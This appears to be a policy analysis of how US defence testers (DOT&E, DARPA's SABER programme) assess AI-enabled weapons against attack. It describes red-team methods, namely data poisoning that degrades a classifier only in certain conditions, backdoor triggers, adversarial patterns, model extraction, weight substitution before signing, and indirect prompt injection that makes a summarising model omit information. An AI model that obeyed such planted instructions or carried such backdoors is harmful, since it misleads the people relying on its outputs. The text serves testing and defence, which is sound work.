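In the introduction to its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E describes AI testing largely as something to prepare for. It wants test ranges, procedures and staff to keep up with weapons that use AI and autonomy. It also plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software so that testers can find operational problems early. In a classifier, these diagnostics could record the input, output, confidence score and model version for each error.

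The service test agencies have published little about how they test machine-learning models. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test agency, issued a new edition of its cyber handbook in October 2025, ten months after Manual 5000.101 took effect. The handbook's summary of changes lists a post-test section, business rules and updated references, and does not mention AI. The summary is short, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy's testers work. Classified tests may also have gone much further than anything made public.

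Better evidence comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its March 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, states that the Pentagon has well-established processes for operational cyber tests but not for operational tests of AI security. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer managing the programme, similarly told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use.

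DARPA had a reason to stress the gap because it was justifying a new programme. But its account fits DOT&E's complaint that cyber test teams lack expertise in attacking and defending AI. It also means that the Department required these attacks in live fire testing before it had a reliable way to carry them out.

### SABER's two exercises

SABER is meant to create an AI red team that can attack complete vehicles in realistic conditions. It focuses on systems that could be in service within one to three years. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, says researchers have mostly tried attacks on AI in simulations or carefully controlled physical settings, and calls the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "largely unknown".

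The plan calls for two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small helicopter-like drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strike. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The drones will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors.

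The team may combine printed patterns, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. It may attack any part of the AI pipeline, including a working copy of the process that retrains the model. But DARPA won't give the team passwords, model weights or sensors with backdoors in advance, so it will have to steal the weights or work without them.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the attackers will get varying amounts of information about the vehicles so that researchers can compare levels of access. This comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results. If a team with no inside information slowed the vehicle by 5% and a team that knew the model's design slowed it by 30%, the developers would have good reason to spend more on secrecy. If both teams slowed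 it by 30%, secrecy would offer little protection.

Each exercise has experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. But by month nine the team will also know the vehicle much better, so any improvement in its attacks could come from the new tools or from eight months of practice. Repeating some of the original attacks at the end would help separate the two.

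DARPA will judge attack methods by their performance, cost and speed. Even a pattern that works every time may be useless against a unit that arrives tomorrow if it takes a month to design.

The team may alter the model's weights to make the vehicle steer badly, but it may not attack the steering directly. This rule lets researchers measure the risk that comes from the AI, but in an acquisition test it would leave out a route that an enemy might find easier.

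The call for proposals also describes an attack that an ordinary operational test could miss. An intruder with access to the stored training data poisons the model so that it performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges. Testers who fly the weapon only at the usual range would then give it a good result.

AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that SABER would last about two years, including about 18 months for building the team and its technology and carrying out assessments. That is the length of two consecutive nine-month exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a two-year programme would run until at least May 2027. DARPA's public documents describe the design of the exercises but do not report whether the team slowed the vehicle or stopped the drones. SABER is a research programme, so even good results would not replace operational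 cyber tests of a particular weapon.

### A cooperative assessment of a drone's classifier

Manual 5000.101 does not explain how to fit attacks on a model into the two phases. Testers could build a procedure for this from the manual's access rules, the existing cyber tests and SABER's design.

In the cooperative assessment of the drone, testers would first record exactly what they are testing. They would take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file on the drone and note the dataset version, the conversion software and settings such as the minimum confidence needed to report a tank. If the drone has several models, each would need its own record.

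Next they check where the data came from. They pick training pictures at random, follow each one back to a camera or supplier, and note who could have changed the picture or its label. If a share $p$ of the pictures is bad, the chance that a random sample of $m$ pictures contains at least one of them is approximately

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

If 500 of 100,000 pictures are poisoned, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 50 are poisoned, the chance falls to 26%. The inspector also has to recognise the bad picture, which may be impossible if the label is correct and the change is small. The testers should therefore also use a supplier's account to try to slip harmless marked pictures into a copy of the dataset, and see whether the developer's checks stop them.

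The testers then follow the model file from the training computers to the drone and try to load an altered version on a spare processor. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result is identical. This may not work for a model, because training involves chance. The Department of Defense notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers can retrain the classifier and compare its answers with those of the original, but must then decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

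Once testers have the weights, they run white-box attacks on the converted model, since that is the version used in flight. They should use several search methods and compare each designed pattern with an ordinary one of the same size.

The search for backdoors needs the weights too. To find hidden threats in software generally, the Department of War suggests automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs in the hope of setting off a trigger. Random patterns are unlikely to set one off in a classifier, because even a black-and-white square of 8 by 8 pixels has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Patterns slightly different from the trigger may also work, but testers will usually do better with a program that uses the weights to look for a pattern that pushes many different pictures towards the same answer.

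Finally, the testers try to copy the classifier by querying it, as an enemy with a captured drone could. They measure how much an enemy could learn from one lost drone by how many pictures they need to make the copy and how often it agrees with the original on new pictures.

### An adversarial assessment with a real crew

The second phase would use the best of these attacks against a unit on a mission. The red team could start with only public information, then receive a captured drone, and finally the model's weights. Adding access in steps would show how much an enemy needs. If the testers hand over the weights because the team failed to steal them, they should report this as a white card.

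The team has to start work long before the crew's mission because it needs time to design and print patterns, and a poisoning attack has to wait for the next retraining. Most operational cyber tests are too short for that. For some of the flights, with inert weapons on board, the team could instead load a model trained on a poisoned copy of the data. Developmental testers already have to report on "supply chain white cards", and this model would be one.

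During the mission, the crew should not know which vehicles carry a pattern. Some vehicles should be plain, some painted with ordinary camouflage of the same size, and some marked with the pattern designed against the classifier. The drone should approach each type under similar conditions.

Suppose the drone makes 40 approaches to vehicles with the designed pattern. The classifier is wrong in 18 of them (45%), the operators correct seven of these mistakes in time, and nine of the remaining 11 lead to a failed mission. Mistakes by the classifier therefore lead to failure in 22.5% of the approaches. With so few approaches, the 95% Wilson interval for this figure runs from 12% to 38%. The testers also need the results for plain vehicles, because the classifier makes some mistakes without an attack.

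These counts show where the attack failed. If the testers recorded only the classifier's answers, they would overstate the harm. If they recorded only mission outcomes, they wouldn't know that the operators had prevented some failures. The Department might then cut the number of operators, assuming the classifier didn't need them.

An operator may correct a classifier's label from "ambulance" to "tank" and assume that bad light caused the error. The observers should therefore record when someone corrected the label, when someone suspected interference and when the defenders heard about it. They should also count the correct labels that the crew rejected after it stopped trusting the classifier.

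Returning a system to an earlier version can leave a backdoor in place. The Department of Defense wants test organisations to support a means of doing this when a fielded system's performance becomes a problem. Suppose the drone carries version 7 of the classifier, and the poisoned pictures entered the dataset before version 5. A crew that goes back to version 6 reloads the backdoor, though everything on the screen looks normal. The testers should repeat the attack on the restored version before they stop timing the recovery.

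### New records for both phases

Most of the usual cyber test records still apply, but a model needs more detail:

| Usual record | Addition for a model |
|---|---|
| Software version | Fingerprint of the weights, dataset version, conversion software and settings |
| Attacker's starting position | Whether the attacker had the weights, could only submit inputs, or had neither, and the number of inputs submitted |
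| Technique and result | Search method, computing time, size of the change, and the result for an ordinary pattern |
| Time to detect | First wrong answer, first correction, first suspicion of an attack and first report |
| Time to restore | The version restored, its training data, and whether the attack still works on it |
| Mission effect | Missed targets, wrongful strikes and correct answers that the crew rejected |

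The first three rows matter most in the cooperative assessment and the others in the adversarial assessment. The testers should also keep the attack software and the patterns so that a later team can use them on the next version.

### Results after a model update

An update can make some results out of date and leave others intact. This division is a reasonable starting point:

| Change | What testers should repeat | What may still hold |
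|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Attacks on the model, the search for backdoors and the independent data test | Findings about the update route, if nobody has changed it |
| Same model on a new processor | Attacks on the converted model and tests of its speed | Checks of the data's origins |
| New sensor | Physical attacks and trials with a crew | Findings about unchanged storage and networks |
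| New attack method | White-box attacks, and flight trials if the new method works better | Checks of the data and the model file |

Results from trials with a crew are the hardest to carry over to a new classifier. If the new classifier makes fewer mistakes but with higher confidence, the operators may catch a smaller share of them.

Testers also have to redesign their attacks after an update. Suppose a printed pattern hid 30% of vehicles from the old classifier and hides only 5% from the new one, but a pattern designed against the new weights would hide 28%. Testing only the old pattern would overstate the improvement, because an enemy who could get the old weights may be able to get the new ones.

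Flight trials for every version would be impractical. If developers retrain the classifier every 90 days and a cyber test takes nine months to plan, they will produce three new versions before the test begins. The plan should therefore specify the procedure rather than one model file, and testers should record the version on the day.

Computers can do much of the repetition, and Manual 5000.101 calls for as much automation as possible. Testers would need a separate set of about 1,100 images for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in successful attacks from 20% to 25%. They would usually need fewer if they used the same images for both versions. A computer could run the attacks before each release, but 1,100 flights would take far too long.

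The programme could then use the results to decide when to fly again. It might require a new trial with a crew if the success rate of white-box attacks rises by five percentage points, if the developers add a data supplier or a sensor, or if a unit reports mistakes that nobody can explain. If each version were compared only with the one before it, five updates that each raised the success rate by two points would never reach the threshold, despite a total rise of ten points. The programme should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that testers attacked in flight.

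## Gaps in the testing of models and data pipelines

A weakness in a trained model can go undetected in both cyber tests even if the testers complete the approved plan. DOT&E has reported some of the shortages that make this possible. Other gaps appear only as omissions in the test rules, and these are weaker evidence because testers may do more than the rules require.

### Shortages that the Director has reported

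In its fiscal 2025 annual report, DOT&E wrote that the Department needs more expertise in software integration and data analytics to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". This need is separate from the lack of AI skills in cyber test teams. Someone can be good at attacking an image classifier without knowing which pictures, and how many, are needed to measure its error rate.

Suppose a drone's classifier is right 96% of the time by day but only 50% at dusk, because an enemy has poisoned the dusk pictures in its training data. If 5% of the test pictures show dusk, the classifier scores about 94% overall. If the unit flies 40% of its missions at dusk, its accuracy across all missions is about 78%. In the cooperative assessment, testers would find well-patched computers and a model with a good score. If the adversarial assessment took place around midday, the crew would notice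 nothing wrong.

In its manual on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense tells operational test agencies to set criteria for an adequate test, and suggests measuring how closely the test data match the training data and the real operating environment. In this case, an analyst making that comparison could discover before any flight that the data include far too few pictures taken at dusk.

The shortage of facilities predates the manual. Inside Defense reported that an August 2023 document, released alongside an AI workshop led by the Director's office, called for test range capabilities that no national range had. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Director's testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI. DOT&E expected its new manuals to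 help but also wanted more resources.

In its latest, more specific requests, DOT&E asks for movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys, to test weapons against modern air defences. Tests of image classifiers need the same replicas, because testing on American lorries won't show whether a classifier fails on an enemy launcher under its usual netting.

DOT&E wants a synthetic range for autonomous systems, where the weapon's real hardware or software operates in a simulated world. If the range draws its scenes with the same graphics program that produced the training pictures, the weapon's classifier may do well only because the two look alike, and the test could hide a weakness. Testers could check for this by comparing the classifier's mistakes on the range with its mistakes in real flights.

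DOT&E also wants simulations that can represent successive attacks. Suppose an enemy corrupts the classifier and then jams the link that operators use to correct it. The mission fails only when both happen, so a simulation that handles one attack at a time would miss the failure. In one run, the operators would correct the classifier's mistakes, and in the next, an uncorrupted classifier would work despite the jamming.

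### Connected systems and software factories

DOT&E didn't say how many of the incomplete survivability plans it saw in fiscal 2025 involved AI. Plans that leave out connected systems are a particular problem for trained models, which often depend on data from somebody else's system.

For example, the drone programme might own the classifier while an intelligence programme owns the store of pictures used to retrain it. Each programme tests its own computers. The intelligence programme lets hundreds of analysts add pictures, which is reasonable for its own work, but the drone's developers assume that someone has checked every picture. Both systems could pass their cyber tests even though any of those analysts could alter what the drone learns. The two programmes need a shared plan that names who will test the connection between their systems.

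DOT&E recommends assessing software factories and supply chains for software in general. These assessments are especially important for models because a reviewer can't check a model's weights by reading them.

A software factory normally digitally signs its updates so that the weapon can reject files from anyone else. An intruder who replaces a model's weights before the factory signs them gets a valid signature on a bad model. Testers in the cooperative assessment might then confirm that the drone rejects unsigned files, and the red team in the adversarial assessment might try to load an unsigned model and fail. Both results would be correct, but the drone would still be carrying the intruder's model.

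To find this weakness, a red team has to attack the factory before the signing step, using a copy of a planned release. A factory may supply several weapons, so one assessment could serve all of them until the factory changes its tools or staff.

### The Senate committee's request on AI survivability

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked DOT&E for work titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which DOT&E lists among six legislative tasks completed in fiscal 2025. DOT&E cites a committee report as the source of the request. This is probably Senate Report 118-188, dated 8 July 2024, which Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* identifies as the committee's report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill.

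DOT&E's list gives the title, the source and the word "Complete". It gives no findings and doesn't state whether the result is classified. The title suggests that the committee asked about survival under attack as well as accuracy, but it doesn't show whether DOT&E attacked any models or just reviewed the available methods.

"Complete" means only that DOT&E considers the committee's request fulfilled. Testers may still be unable to measure how well AI systems survive an attack, and DOT&E was still asking for the necessary expertise in the same annual report. Congress has remained interested in the subject. The cyberspace title of the fiscal 2026 defence act includes a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

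### Reinforcement learning and generative AI

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI, and there is no public sign that the department has ended that exclusion.

Programmes that use these methods still have to follow the general instruction and the survivability manual, so a red team can attack their networks. But they can argue that they don't have to test for poisoning, evasion or extraction, keep an independent test set, or give testers the training data.

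The exclusion is not entirely consistent with the rest of the manual, which lists "hallucinations" with data poisoning among the conditions that test plans must cover. The glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is a fault of generative AI. A cautious programme could therefore follow the manual anyway, while one short of time could cite the exclusion as a reason not to.

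The Pentagon has begun using generative AI widely. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. A chatbot that drafts emails isn't a weapon and may never need a live fire test, but the exclusion matters more if a similar model summarises intelligence for the people who choose targets.

An enemy could attack a model that writes summaries for staff by publishing a web page with a hidden instruction to leave out a certain road. If the model processes the page and follows the instruction, the staff get a fluent summary with the road missing. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. A scanner would classify the page as ordinary, and a red team focused on stealing passwords might never try this attack.

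Testers can plant pages like this in a copy of the model's sources and compare the summaries with the originals. They have to repeat each attack, because a generative model can give different answers to the same request. If an instruction works 5% of the time, testers have only a 64% chance of seeing it work in 20 attempts and need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. A headquarters that made 200 summaries a day from that page would get about ten bad ones a day.

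Reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because the model learns how to act instead of how to assign labels. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has learned in a simulator to turn away from approaching missiles. An enemy might discover that a cheap decoy flown on a certain path makes it turn away every time. The enemy hasn't broken into anything or altered any data, and the aircraft is doing what its training rewarded. A cooperative search of the aircraft's computers would find no fault, and an adversarial assessment would reveal the weakness only if the testers happened to fly a decoy on that path.

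Testers can't try every sequence of enemy moves, because an enemy with four possible moves at each of 20 moments has about 1.1 trillion sequences to choose from. A better approach would be to give the red team a copy of the model and the simulator, let a program search for enemy moves that make the mission fail, and repeat the most successful ones in flight tests.

The Director's oversight list includes the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The list doesn't show how developers trained the software for these or any other aircraft, so outsiders can't tell how many of the listed weapons the exclusion affects.

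### Data tables with no field for the model

The data tables in the Department's February 2025 cyber guidebook have fields for network addresses, ports and privileges, but none for training data, model version or altered inputs. Even if a test plan covers AI, the records can therefore leave out the details needed to interpret the results.

Omitting the model version from the test record could hide a weakness that affects only part of a fleet. Suppose a unit has 12 drones with the same software version, but four of them carry an older classifier. A printed pattern fools three of the four older classifiers and none of the eight newer ones. Without the model version, the record shows three successes in 12 attempts, which a reader might attribute to the light or the angle. If the version made no difference, the chance of all three successes occurring on drones with the older classifier would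 be less than 2%. If the testers used only drones with the newer classifier, they would find no problem, although a third of the unit's drones had the weakness.

A table designed to record computer intrusions also has no suitable fields for an attack that uses a pattern painted on a roof. The pattern has no network address, uses no port and gains no privileges, so an observer would leave the usual fields blank. An analyst might later conclude that no attack took place during that flight and blame the operator for the missed target.

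If test reports have no field for training data, analysts may not connect similar failures in different weapons. For example, if a drone and a ground vehicle both misidentify the same launcher, two test teams may each report a small loss of accuracy. If both reports listed the same dataset number, an analyst could see that both models had been trained on the same supplier's pictures.

A careful tester can still record the omitted information elsewhere, and much of it should already be in the programme's data cards and model cards. But nothing in the cyber tables links an attack to a specific card. The Director could require that link before approving the test plan for any weapon with a trained model, without waiting for a new guidebook.

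### Training systems outside the system under test

Under DOT&E's 2018 guidance, the environment for an operational cyber test can include the hardware, software, users, maintainers and defenders, as well as "other systems that exchange information with the system under test". The list also includes "training", but this almost certainly means the training of people, since it appears next to support documentation.

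Planners can read this description narrowly or broadly. The computers that train a drone's classifier may be in another state and may send it one file every few months. The company that labels the pictures never communicates with the drone. The last column of this table is an inference from the 2018 wording:

| System | Contact with the drone | Would a typical test include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | Constant during flight | Yes |
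| Maintenance laptop | Between flights | Yes, if planners trace indirect connections |
| Update server | When a new model is ready | Perhaps, but often with no update due during the test |
| Training computers | Only through the update server | Probably not |
| Labelling company | None | Almost certainly not |

The systems at the bottom of the table have the most influence over what the classifier learns. So even if testers find no problems in the ground station and the laptop, a commander knows little about whether someone has tampered with the model.

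A made-up calculation shows how much risk could remain. Suppose five organisations handle the data and the model before the drone receives it, and each has a 3% chance per year of a hidden compromise that reaches the model. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

$$1-0.97^5\approx14\%.$$

If a test removed all the risk from the last organisation in the chain, the total risk would fall only to about 11%. Testing that organisation would still be worthwhile, but the commander shouldn't treat the result as an assessment of the whole chain.

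A better rule would include every system that can change the model's weights, however rarely it communicates with the weapon. Planners could decide which of these a red team should attack and which need only an inspection. If a supplier refused to allow either, the test report would have to list the refusal as a limitation, as it does when a ship's owner puts a network off-limits.

Small suppliers may object, with some reason, that they can't afford repeated test attacks by every programme that buys their pictures. The Department could assess a shared supplier once and give the results to all the supplier's customers. It would also need the right to assess subcontractors, since a labelling company may send the work to people the drone's developers don't know about.

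### Can developmental tests fill the gaps?

Defenders of the present system can point out that operational tests come too late to examine a data pipeline. Developmental testers can work beside the engineers while the model is still changing, and removing a bad dataset before training is much cheaper than retraining a fielded model.

The rules for developmental tests cover more of the pipeline. The outline of the cyber developmental guidebook that CSIAC presented in July 2025 has separate appendices on the attack surface and the technology supply chain. The Department of Defense's manual on developmental cyber tests has a table of changing parts of the attack surface and other tables for the data in test plans and reports. The department also recommends adversarial testing and continuous testing as good practice for autonomous systems.

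DOT&E plans to make more use of data from contractors, developmental tests and early use in the field, and has called for greatly reducing or even eliminating the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing. If developmental testers have already attacked the training computers thoroughly, an operational team has little reason to repeat those attacks.

This is a good answer for datasets, training computers and software factories, if someone does the tests and passes on the full records. It is less convincing for the effect on a mission, which depends on the crew. DOT&E listed a lack of operational context in developmental testing among the limitations it found in fiscal 2025.

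### Immature methods

It is also reasonable to hesitate before requiring tests that nobody knows how to do well. A programme might comply by running a weak attack and reporting that the model resisted it, which would be worse than admitting it had not run a test. The Department of Defense accepts that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

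Testers can still use immature methods to find serious faults. They can show that a tarpaulin makes the drone miss a launcher without having an agreed measure of robustness, though they need better methods to conclude that no such trick exists. The Department could therefore require exploratory attacks on reinforcement learning and generative models now, without a pass mark, and use the results to develop the formal procedures.

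Monitoring after fielding could catch some of what the tests miss. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, endorsed continuous testing from the first requirements to maintenance, including monitoring during operation. Such monitoring might detect that the share of vehicles labelled as lorries had doubled in a week, but it would probably miss a backdoor that hid one launcher a month, because nobody would know the launcher had been there.

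Developing better methods also takes staff. GAO noted that the May 2025 order covered any function not required by statute, so research on how to attack new kinds of models could be cut. But DOT&E still lists improving its test methods as part of its mission.

### The value of faster fielding

Delay can also do harm. If a drone with an imperfect classifier finds launchers that a unit would otherwise miss, another year of testing could lead to deaths that the drone would have prevented. The enemy's equipment also changes, so a classifier that is tested for too long may be out of date when it reaches units. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025), a paper on reforming the test system, describes the office's history as a continuing balance between statutory rigour and flexibility for programmes.

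The history also shows the danger of testing too little. Jones traces the office's creation in 1983 to frustration in both parties with service-led programmes that bypassed rigorous operational evaluation. The watchdog group POGO cites the M16 rifle, which reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat.

Rifles jam one at a time, but every drone with the same model weights has the same weakness, and an enemy who finds it can use it against all of them on the same day. The case for fielding a model quickly is therefore strongest when the unit can limit the damage. The Department could give an early model to a few units, let it suggest targets but not engage them, keep an older version that predates any suspect data, and continue test attacks on the model in the meantime.

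DOT&E published seven early fielding reports in fiscal 2025, on systems ranging from fighter software to rifles. It named a lack of operational testing before early fielding as one reason for rating tests inadequate or only partly adequate. Fielding a weapon early gives testers real data sooner, but they can use it to judge its AI model only if the unit records the model's inputs and outputs and what was actually there.

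### What classified tests might change

Testers may already have attacked models in secret programmes. The Pentagon has good reason to hide the methods, since a public account of how to fool a missile's classifier would help an enemy. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done the tests.

It is less likely that such tests are routine. DOT&E knows about classified tests of the weapons it oversees, yet it reported in March 2026 that cyber test teams needed more expertise in AI. The AI manual also applies to secret work in special access programmes, so its exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI does too, unless a classified supplement covers those methods.

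The public may get less information in future. In 2026 the Department removed DOT&E's reports from public view, saying this would strengthen operational security. POGO found that the annual reports and oversight lists were still on the Department's website on 17 August, although the links to them had gone, and published its own copies. DOT&E could disclose how many of the weapons it oversees contain trained models, and how many of those models a red team has attacked, without naming any weapon or describing any weakness.
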